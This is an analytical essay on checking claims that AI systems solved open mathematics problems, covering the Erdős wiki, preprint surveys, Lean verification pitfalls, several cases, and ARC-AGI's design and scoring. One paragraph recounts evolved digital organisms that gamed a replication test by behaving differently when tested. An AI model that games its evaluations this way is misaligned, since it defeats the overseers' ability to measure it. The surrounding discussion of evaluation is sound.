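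The wiki lets readers check what a headline number counts. Scientific American reported that, according to Tao's page, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of this help was literature search, which is useful but is a different skill from producing a proof. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, for instance, used ChatGPT to find forgotten published solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to eleven more.

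Jiang, Tao and colleagues counted the entries in each of the wiki's categories. The data run to 30 June 2026, after which the page was no longer updated. A problem can have more than one record and appear in several categories.

| Category | What it covers | Problems | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Little human involvement, no comparable literature found | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Little human involvement, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
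| AI building on literature | Little human involvement, comparable literature known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | AI-assisted search for earlier work | 77 | 84 |
| Formalisation | A proof or result put into a formal language | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | Help with wording or exposition | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | Help with calculations | 3 | 3 |

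The first three rows describe work that AI did largely by itself. Comparable literature existed for 63 of their 124 records, just over half. For the 86 records in the first two rows, nobody had identified comparable literature beforehand, but somebody later found it for 25 of them (29%). That share can only rise as people keep searching, because each new find moves a record from the first row to the second.

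These numbers cover only the cases listed on the wiki, and Jiang and colleagues warn against reading them as success rates. The wiki does not give the number of problems that people attempted. Its editors chose cases selectively and listed full solutions alongside partial, incorrect and unverified ones. The wiki uses its own labels for human involvement, with no fixed threshold. Jiang and colleagues also caution that an obscure problem is not necessarily difficult, and that a formal proof of a weakened version of a conjecture does not settle the conjecture itself.

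The wiki is nevertheless more careful than most announcements, because it separates original work from literature search and keeps entries whose status later changed. But it can't show how often AI tools fail, and Tao's January estimate came from Ivanisvili and Seven's database instead.

### A survey of every mathematics preprint

One way to avoid hand-picking cases is to screen every paper from a set period. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) downloaded all 32,944 papers submitted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 with mathematics as a main or secondary subject. They gave the text of each paper to a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a questionnaire about whether the authors disclosed using AI, what they used it for, which open problems the paper addressed, and whether AI had played a critical part in any solution. The model had to support its judgments about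 AI use with a word-for-word quotation from the paper.

The model found disclosed AI use in 3,575 papers. In 1,712 of these the use was substantive, meaning that AI had helped with the mathematics itself, for example by constructing a proof. Papers with substantive use rose from 1.39% of submissions in March to 14.09% in the first twenty days of August. Some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to disclose, since the survey can't detect undisclosed use.

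In the 1,712 papers, Jin and colleagues identified 717 records of named open problems. They classed 510 as fully resolved, 93 as partially resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. Of the fully resolved ones, 329 were proofs of the conjectured statement and 181 were disproofs.

The resolved records make up 71% of the total, but that is not the share of attempted open problems that AI solves, because most failures were never written up. The researchers did not select papers for being impressive, but they could only survey what authors had chosen to report. The figure also gives little indication of how much AI did. A paper enters this group if AI made any substantive contribution, so a mathematician who solved a problem and then used AI to formalise the proof could add to the count.

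The survey also seems to misclassify some problems. The 50 oldest problems it lists as resolved include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which is also long established. The papers behind these records more likely contain new formal proofs of old theorems than solutions to open problems. The sum-product conjecture appears twice, from two papers, and a single paper accounts for three of the 50 records, so the number of records differs from the number of problems and the number of papers.

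The survey gives the mean length of a paper as 1.93 pages but also as about 105,757 characters, which would fill dozens of pages, so at least one of these measurements must be wrong. The error doesn't directly affect the count of open problems, but it is a reason not to rely on the finer details until the human check is finished. For that check, Jin and colleagues recruited more than ten volunteers to answer the same questionnaire by hand for a sample drawn from about 5,000 papers that mention AI models. The work was still under way when they published.

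The researchers are suitably cautious about their results. They treat the 510 resolutions as claims made in AI-assisted papers, and they note that some of these papers may contain errors or repeat earlier work. The survey provides stronger evidence about how AI use is spreading, because it measures that use against the full set of submissions, and a moderate number of misread papers could not explain the tenfold rise between March and August.

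### What collections show that a fixed test would miss

Missing failures matter less when the aim is to learn what kinds of solution occur. For example, the collections suggest that AI systems do not settle open problems mainly by searching through huge numbers of cases for a counterexample. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release ended in a counterexample, and in the survey of preprints about 35% of the resolved records were disproofs of any kind. These shares would mislead if proofs were much more likely than disproofs to be published, but there is no obvious reason for a large difference. Tao noticed that in early work on the Erdős problems, solutions that AI produced entirely by itself tended to be short and to follow a standard technique, while harder or more original ones tended to involve more human help.

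The problems in these records also mattered to somebody before an AI system attempted them. In the survey of preprints, 329 of the 717 records included the year the problem was posed, and 92 of those problems dated from before 2000. Age is an imperfect sign of importance, since some old problems are just neglected. Still, nobody posed them to test machines, and solving one gives mathematicians something they can use. The survey also includes newer problems, including 36 posed in 2026 that other people had little time to try.

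Open-ended collections can also catch behaviour that no test designer anticipated. When Ofria discovered that some of his digital organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, he changed the test so that its inputs looked like those of the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Certain tasks sped up copying, and Lehman and colleagues explain that the organisms now performed these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem only when he stopped testing organisms in isolation and began comparing each one's actual copying rate with that of its ancestors. A benchmark that recorded only passes and failures would have counted the organisms that got through by chance as ordinary passes.

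The collections differ most in what they record about failures and human help.

| Collection | What got a case in | Who checked it | Failures recorded | Human help recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital evolution anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues | A researcher submitted a surprising result and the organisers selected it | The contributors and organisers | No count of unsurprising runs | In some stories, including how researchers fixed the flaw |
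| AM's concepts, *Evaluating AM* | The program defined the concept | Lenat | Yes, 60 to 70 of about 200 concepts | Yes, but only in general terms |
| October 2026 mathematics release, OpenAI | The company selected it from its model's output | Lean for 42% of the problems; the company repaired or withdrew some papers | Only the approximate number of problems posed | Prompts for ten proofs |
| Wiki on Erdős problems, as counted by Jiang and colleagues | Editors learned of an AI contribution and listed it | Varies; some entries are unverified | Some incorrect and partial results, but no number of attempts | Yes, as significant or not |
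| Survey of preprints, Jin and colleagues | Authors submitted a paper and disclosed substantive AI use | A language model classified the authors' claims; nobody checked the mathematics for the survey | Problems still open or partly solved, but only in submitted papers | As far as authors disclosed it |

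## What happened when discovery claims were checked

An announcement that AI has solved an open problem usually implies that the solution is correct, that nobody had found it before, that the AI system did most of the work, and that the problem was hard. Each claim needs a separate check, since some may be true and others false. Checking correctness requires examining the proof, and checking novelty requires searching the earlier literature. Human contribution includes prompts, guidance and any earlier human work the solution relies on. Difficulty has no agreed measure, so people judge it by expert opinion and the history of failed attempts. Some evaluators already assess such questions separately. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that about 30 referees gave AI solutions separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution in the third round of First Proof.

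### Problems that somebody had already solved

In October 2025 an announcement credited GPT-5 with solving a group of open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in the existing literature. The work began when Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that he asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke then searched for more.

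The mistake was easy to make because a problem on Thomas Bloom's list could be labeled "open" simply because nobody had matched it to a known solution. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were already years old. Matching a problem to its solution can take skill. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper, whose author did not know that the remark solved an Erdős problem.

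People who asked a model for a new proof could also mistake a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now made it twice, and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

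A formal proof does little to show that a result is new. Liu lists Problem 397 among the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro produced in January 2026 and that Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, formalised in Lean, but the problem matched a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. The match also suggests that the problem was not especially difficult, because the test selects school students for the International Mathematical Olympiad and its setters expected strong teenagers to be able to solve the problem under exam conditions.

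The solution to problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others, was new but close to published work. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found it with GPT-5.2 Pro in early January, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. On 5 March Terence Tao added a correction to his posts about the result, noting that the AI system's methods were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance had since written a short note showing that his methods also solved the problem. Tao said the AI solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording was faulty and allowed trivial answers.

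One old paper can refute a claim of novelty, but no search can prove that such a paper does not exist. The First Proof team tried its first set of questions on language models to check that no answers were in the models' training data. A partial proof for the question Martin Hairer contributed later turned up in an archived copy of his own website, where he had overlooked it. Novelty is easier to establish for a famous problem, because many specialists would have noticed an earlier solution.

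### When the formal theorem differs from the announced one

A Lean proof establishes only the statement as encoded in Lean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. The first is whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. The others are whether Lean can process the code without errors, whether the code really establishes the theorem as written, and whether it relies on a flaw in Lean itself.

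Buzzard illustrates the first question with a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting all three to 0 gives a counterexample, even though the statement looks right. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

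Of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a proof with a Lean file could easily assume it does.

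Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI offered a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts spent weeks checking it. An early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November they had found that OpenAI's formal theorem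 was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

The committee accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Douglas and colleagues cite both shortcomings as reasons to hold such material for a short, fixed period before release. The result solves only half of the Millennium Prize problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which also requires a proof that the theory's particles cannot have arbitrarily small mass.

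OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, also covered less than people first thought. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published version narrowed the announced claim and that the company would not claim the Millennium Prize. According to Liu, the proof shows that a flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, which differs from the unforced problem. Critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that they also disputed the credit, although OpenAI denied any ties to other research.

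A proof checker cannot resolve a dispute about credit. It accepts the same proof whether a model wrote it after one prompt or a team guided the model for a year. After OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Settling that would require evidence about the training data, the prompts and the model's intermediate work. The checker also does not measure difficulty, since it would accept a page of routine algebra as well as a proof that people had failed to find for a century.

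### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Problem 1196 is about how large such sets can be, by a particular measure of size. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. In spring 2026 Price, who had left college before finishing, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model solved it.

The model's method surprised specialists. Human mathematicians had started from Erdős's own formulation in terms of probability. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the model took another route and produced a correct proof in less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Lichtman, Tao, Price, Barreto and others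 described the result in a paper in May.

The evidence that people contributed little to the solution of problem 1196 is unusually good. Price says that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he is unlikely to have supplied the main idea. With problem 728, by contrast, he and Barreto had learned to word their prompts so that a problem seemed easier than it was, because GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that the answer was unknown. People still did essential work on problem 1196 after the model had finished, since Barreto helped Price find mathematicians who could check his results. The two had also been trying models on batches of problems since December, so this success came from a larger number of attempts.

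The short proof makes the problem's difficulty harder to judge. Sixty years without a solution suggests that the problem was hard, but if everyone started from the same formulation, they did not search the alternatives thoroughly. The model may have succeeded by trying a starting point that experts had passed over. That is useful in research, but it does not show that the model could carry out a long, technically demanding argument.

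### The planar unit distance conjecture

How many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if there are *n* points on a flat sheet? Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two equilateral triangles with unit sides and one side in common give five. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum is *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average number of unit distances per point would then grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*, however small.

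In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It constructed arrangements in which the number of unit distances per point grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of *n*. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies number fields, the systems formed by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. Number theorists had developed these tools long before, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. On Boden's scale, the proof is an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas.

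Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a simpler version, which OpenAI released with its announcement. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". The work that followed is better evidence than comments published alongside a company's announcement. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

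The problem may have been a little easier than it seemed, because most mathematicians had believed the conjecture was true and so had less reason to look for a counterexample. But Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, called the construction "intimidating", so it was probably not an easy answer that everyone had missed.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The autumn results included a proof of a central conjecture about the limits of computation. It concerns systems of many variables, each with *k* possible values, in which each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, finding it is easy, because a solver can try each value for one variable and follow the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes intractable when a few constraints have to fail. Specifically, he conjectured that for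 every small ε there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than ε of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The conjecture matters because it implies that many known approximation methods are the best possible. One such method, an algorithm from the 1990s, splits a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

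OpenAI released its proof on 6 October with a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That would make it more novel than the unit distance proof, which applied existing tools to a new problem, but this is one expert's early judgement. A post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) described most or all of the papers as hard to read even for experts, and mentioned a colleague who had asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

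A specialist can recognise what is new in a proof and still not know where the idea came from. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is by a researcher whose earlier paper was the starting point for another OpenAI proof. The proof is about players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. He found that it overcame the limits of his strategy with techniques that operator theorists, as a group, probably knew. But he could not explain a leap of intuition in OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning, and he wanted to know why anyone would have tried that approach. Until experts can answer such questions, it is hard to measure how much a solution differs from earlier work.

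### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, the critical line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note.

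Mathematicians have checked few results so thoroughly. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, so there was little risk that it was weaker than the actual hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an invalid one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

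*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts.

1. The hard part compares weighted counts of primes up to *x* with their expected values. It shows that certain combinations of the differences never rise above about the square root of *x*, throughout ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) that start as late as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the combinations above that limit, so there is no such zero.
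3. The zeta function has a symmetry that would reflect any zero on the left to one on the right, so there is none on the left either.

The last two parts use well-understood methods, and the new ideas are in the first. Alpöge traces it to Stepanov's proof of a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √*x* links.

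Humans contributed far more here than they did to problem 1196. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogue, although he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is the better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone. The main account of who did what also comes from a participant employed by the model's developer.

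There is little doubt that the problem was hard, since the best mathematicians had failed to solve it for more than 160 years. The size of the code is a much poorer guide to difficulty. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length.

Understanding has come more slowly than verification. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with AI help, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the path to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. It says its prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

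### How the claims compare

| Claim | Correctness | Novelty | Human contribution | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, October 2025 | Not in dispute | Failed; solutions already published | People had written the solutions | Shows skill at searching, not proving |
| Problem 333 | Not in dispute | Failed; Erdős solved it by 1977 | Prompting | Not a particularly important problem |
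| Problem 397 | Passed | Failed; in a 2012 test | Small | Competition level |
| Problem 728 | Passed | Partly; methods close to a 2014 paper | Carefully worded prompts | Minor problem, known methods |
| Problem 1196 | Passed | Passed; new route | Very small before checking | Open for 60 years, but a short proof |
| Unit distance | Passed | Passed; existing tools in a new place | OpenAI credits its model | High |
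| Unique Games | Passed | Passed; new construction | Probably small; most October results took one prompt | High |
| Yang–Mills existence | Passed after stronger tests | New theorem resting on earlier work | Earlier work not properly credited | High, but half of the prize problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Passed | Passed | Large; months of expert guidance | Very high |

No claim in the table failed on correctness, although the Yang–Mills theorem needed stronger tests. Selection bias helps explain this, because people tend to drop a proof once someone finds a serious error. Wrong proofs are common. During the first round of First Proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt looked over many of the circulating solutions and found most of them bogus.

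A problem's fame is not a reliable measure of its difficulty. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about when a polynomial map can be reversed, in all dimensions three and higher. According to Liu, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. A headline saying the conjecture had been disproved would be accurate, but many readers would overestimate how much of the problem had been resolved.

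### How retelling changes a claim

Retelling bias is easy to see in an older story about machine learning. An army supposedly trained a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work until somebody noticed that the tank pictures showed cloudy days and the others sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Other versions reverse the weather, replace it with the time of day or change the army. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of them and concluded that the event probably never happened. Neural networks do sometimes learn accidental features of their training data, but this story is not good evidence for it.

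A modern claim can change within days, even when the original document is online. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres repeated the number on 23 November, the same day that Alpöge admitted it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as about 60,000. The same article makes a smaller error by attributing the statement certifying the proof to the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which had only endorsed it. Neither error affects whether the proof is correct, but the exaggerated page count could mislead anyone who used length to judge how hard the problem was or how much work the model had done.

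## How ARC-AGI controls what is new

Anyone checking a discovery claim has to determine afterwards whether the result was new, and no literature search can settle that for certain. ARC-AGI tries to ensure novelty beforehand by using tasks that should be new to every system and keeping some of them secret.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can write a strategy into the program or train it on as many games as they can afford. Chollet called this "buying" skill, and skill gained this way shows little about how well the machine would learn anything else.

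Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts to learn, and experience is the practice or data it then receives. The difficulty of generalising depends on how far the test differs from what the system has practised. If two systems start with the same priors and practise a set of unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet also gave a mathematical version, but he thought it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

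Under this definition, a score is evidence about learning only if the tester knows how much the test-taker had practised. That is hard to find out for a system trained on a large share of the internet, so the practical solution is to set tasks that nobody could have practised for.

The tasks also have to be new to the developers. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric questions like those in intelligence tests. Evans knew what such questions looked like and could write a method for them into the program, so in Chollet's view it was Evans who had solved the test. Chollet used the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

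### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe a puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, that they call "Color the Boxes".

1. In each example, horizontal and vertical lines cut an otherwise empty input grid into nine boxes. The output has the same lines, but five of the boxes now have colours.
2. The box above the middle one is always red, the box below it blue, the box to its left yellow and the box to its right green. The middle box is magenta, and the corner boxes stay empty. The lines fall in different places in different examples, so the colour must depend on where a box lies in relation to the others. A rule based on the coordinates of individual cells would fail.
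3. The solver copies the test grid, finds its nine boxes and fills in the five colours.

The designer paired red with up arbitrarily, so a solver can learn the pairing only from the puzzle's examples, however much it has read. But a system that has already seen many grids with dividing lines will have learned which parts of the grid to check.

### How the grid puzzles limit preparation

People write the tasks by hand, and each task has its own rule. Chollet avoided generating them all from a single program because a developer who figured out how it worked could solve every task at once.

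The tasks rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the ideas about the world that people seem to have from birth or early childhood. It covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A puzzle may require the solver to see that a shape continues behind another, count up to about ten, or complete a symmetrical pattern. It can't use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean. This restriction is meant to let people and machines start with the same knowledge, but Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate and that the puzzles may not capture it well.

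The third control is keeping some tasks secret. The public tasks show developers the format. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so the testers have to send the tasks there and they might leak. For the private set, competitors submit their code, and the organisers run it on a machine with no internet connection. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

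Even a private set can leak information through its scores. The organisers used the same 100 private tasks in every major competition from 2020 to 2024 and reported roughly 10,000 scores. A competitor who changes a program and sees its score rise has learned a little about the hidden tasks. Over thousands of entries, programs can become tuned to those 100 tasks even though no competitor has seen them.

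Finally, the designers test the tasks on people to rule out impossible puzzles as a reason for failure. This evidence was thin for the first version, since only two people tried the private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task.

### What the second version changed

The best entry in the 2020 competition solved only 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Chollet and colleagues concluded that computing power, without much reasoning, might be enough to solve nearly half the private set.

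ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules longer and more dependent on one another. This makes brute force much more expensive. A program with a library of 100 operations can try all 10,000 two-step combinations easily, but there are 10 billion five-step ones. The new tasks combine rules in several ways:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into a hole of the same shape.
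- **Steps in sequence.** The solver places objects one after another, and the right place for each depends on where the previous one went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outlines determines which side.
- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle.** Rectangles with holes in them serve as a key. Each gives the colour for shapes with the same number of holes.

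Reviewers also compared tasks side by side to look for overlap. If they judged that one program would probably solve two tasks, they did not keep both.

This time the human testing was much larger, with 407 participants, and each task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two of them. Participants' occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with their performance, which supports the claim that the tasks need no specialist knowledge. The designers also used the results to balance the sets, so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private tasks differed by no more than one percentage point. If a system does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, overfitting is therefore a likelier explanation than a difference in difficulty.

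### From puzzles to games

In the grid puzzles, the solver gets all the evidence at the start. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a better test would let the solver ask for more examples and would measure how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, adopts the idea of an interactive test and consists of 135 small games. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a studio to make them.

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours.
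2. The player chooses an action. Depending on the game, the options may include up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell.
3. The game shows the result as one or more new grids and then waits. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes give no advantage.
4. When the player meets the hidden winning condition, the next level begins. Every game should have at least six levels.

The instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to discover by experiment what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, and wasted moves lower the score.

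The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels add new mechanics or combine earlier ones. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of ls20, a game in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. In level 2, the player must rotate the symbol and refuel at stations that work only once. Level 3 includes something that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the object that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time contact with it before running out of energy. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 354 mechanics across all 25 public games, 320 of which players need to finish the games.

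The games again rely on Core Knowledge. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". The foundation also ran programs that chose actions at random, to make sure that players could rarely win by luck. It set a limit of one random win in 10,000 tries at a level, but it accepts better odds on the opening level. In the game ls20, a random player wins the opening level once in 355 tries.

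To check that two games were different enough, the foundation compared the programs that would solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This threshold is lenient because if the shortest program for each game is 100 lines long, a program that solves both must also have at least 100 lines, which is exactly half the combined length. Only games with practically the same solution would fail. The designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but the foundation describes no similar test for those.

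ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The sets in ARC-AGI-2 matched in difficulty, but the private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. The foundation made this change because developers can now have a model write and solve millions of puzzles like the public ones. If the hidden tasks resembled the public ones, the model would have practised for them without seeing any. However, a drop from public to private scores no longer points to overfitting, because the private games are harder anyway.

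### The human baseline

The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Its technical report counts 486 participants, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level.

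Under this selection rule, the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people have won each game, not that a typical person wins them all. ARC Prize's figures for the public games add up to 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All 10 players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The private games are supposed to be harder than the public ones.

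momom2, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, objected that the foundation had in effect guaranteed high human scores, because it kept only games that some people solved and then set the human standard from the successful players. This is a fair objection to reading "100%" as the human average. It does less damage to the comparison of efficiency, which shows whether an AI system learns a level in as few moves as people who managed to complete it. But those people are an increasingly select group in the later levels, as weaker players drop out. If only two people complete a level, the baseline rests on the slower of them.

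### The action-efficiency score

The games have their own scoring system, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE, which compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline. Let *h* be the baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the system takes to complete it. The technical report defines the level's score as

*S* = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))²

A level that the system does not complete scores zero. In a game with *n* levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the system completes the first *k* levels, its score for the game is the smaller of two numbers:

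- the weight of the completed levels as a share of the total, (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)
- the weighted average of the level scores, (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The final score is the plain average over all the games.

In a hypothetical level, four people finish in 18, 21, 24 and 30 actions. The baseline, *h*, is the "upper median", which is the slower of the middle two results when the number of players is even, so *h* is 24. An AI system that needs 40 actions scores (24/40)² = 0.36, or 36%. If this is the fourth of six levels, it carries 4/21 of the weight, so the system gains about 7 percentage points towards its game score, compared with about 19 for matching the baseline. If it completes no later levels, its game score cannot exceed 10/21, or about 48%, however efficiently it played.

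Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency heavily. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, testers stop a run when it reaches five times the human median number of actions for a level, when completing the level would score only 4%.

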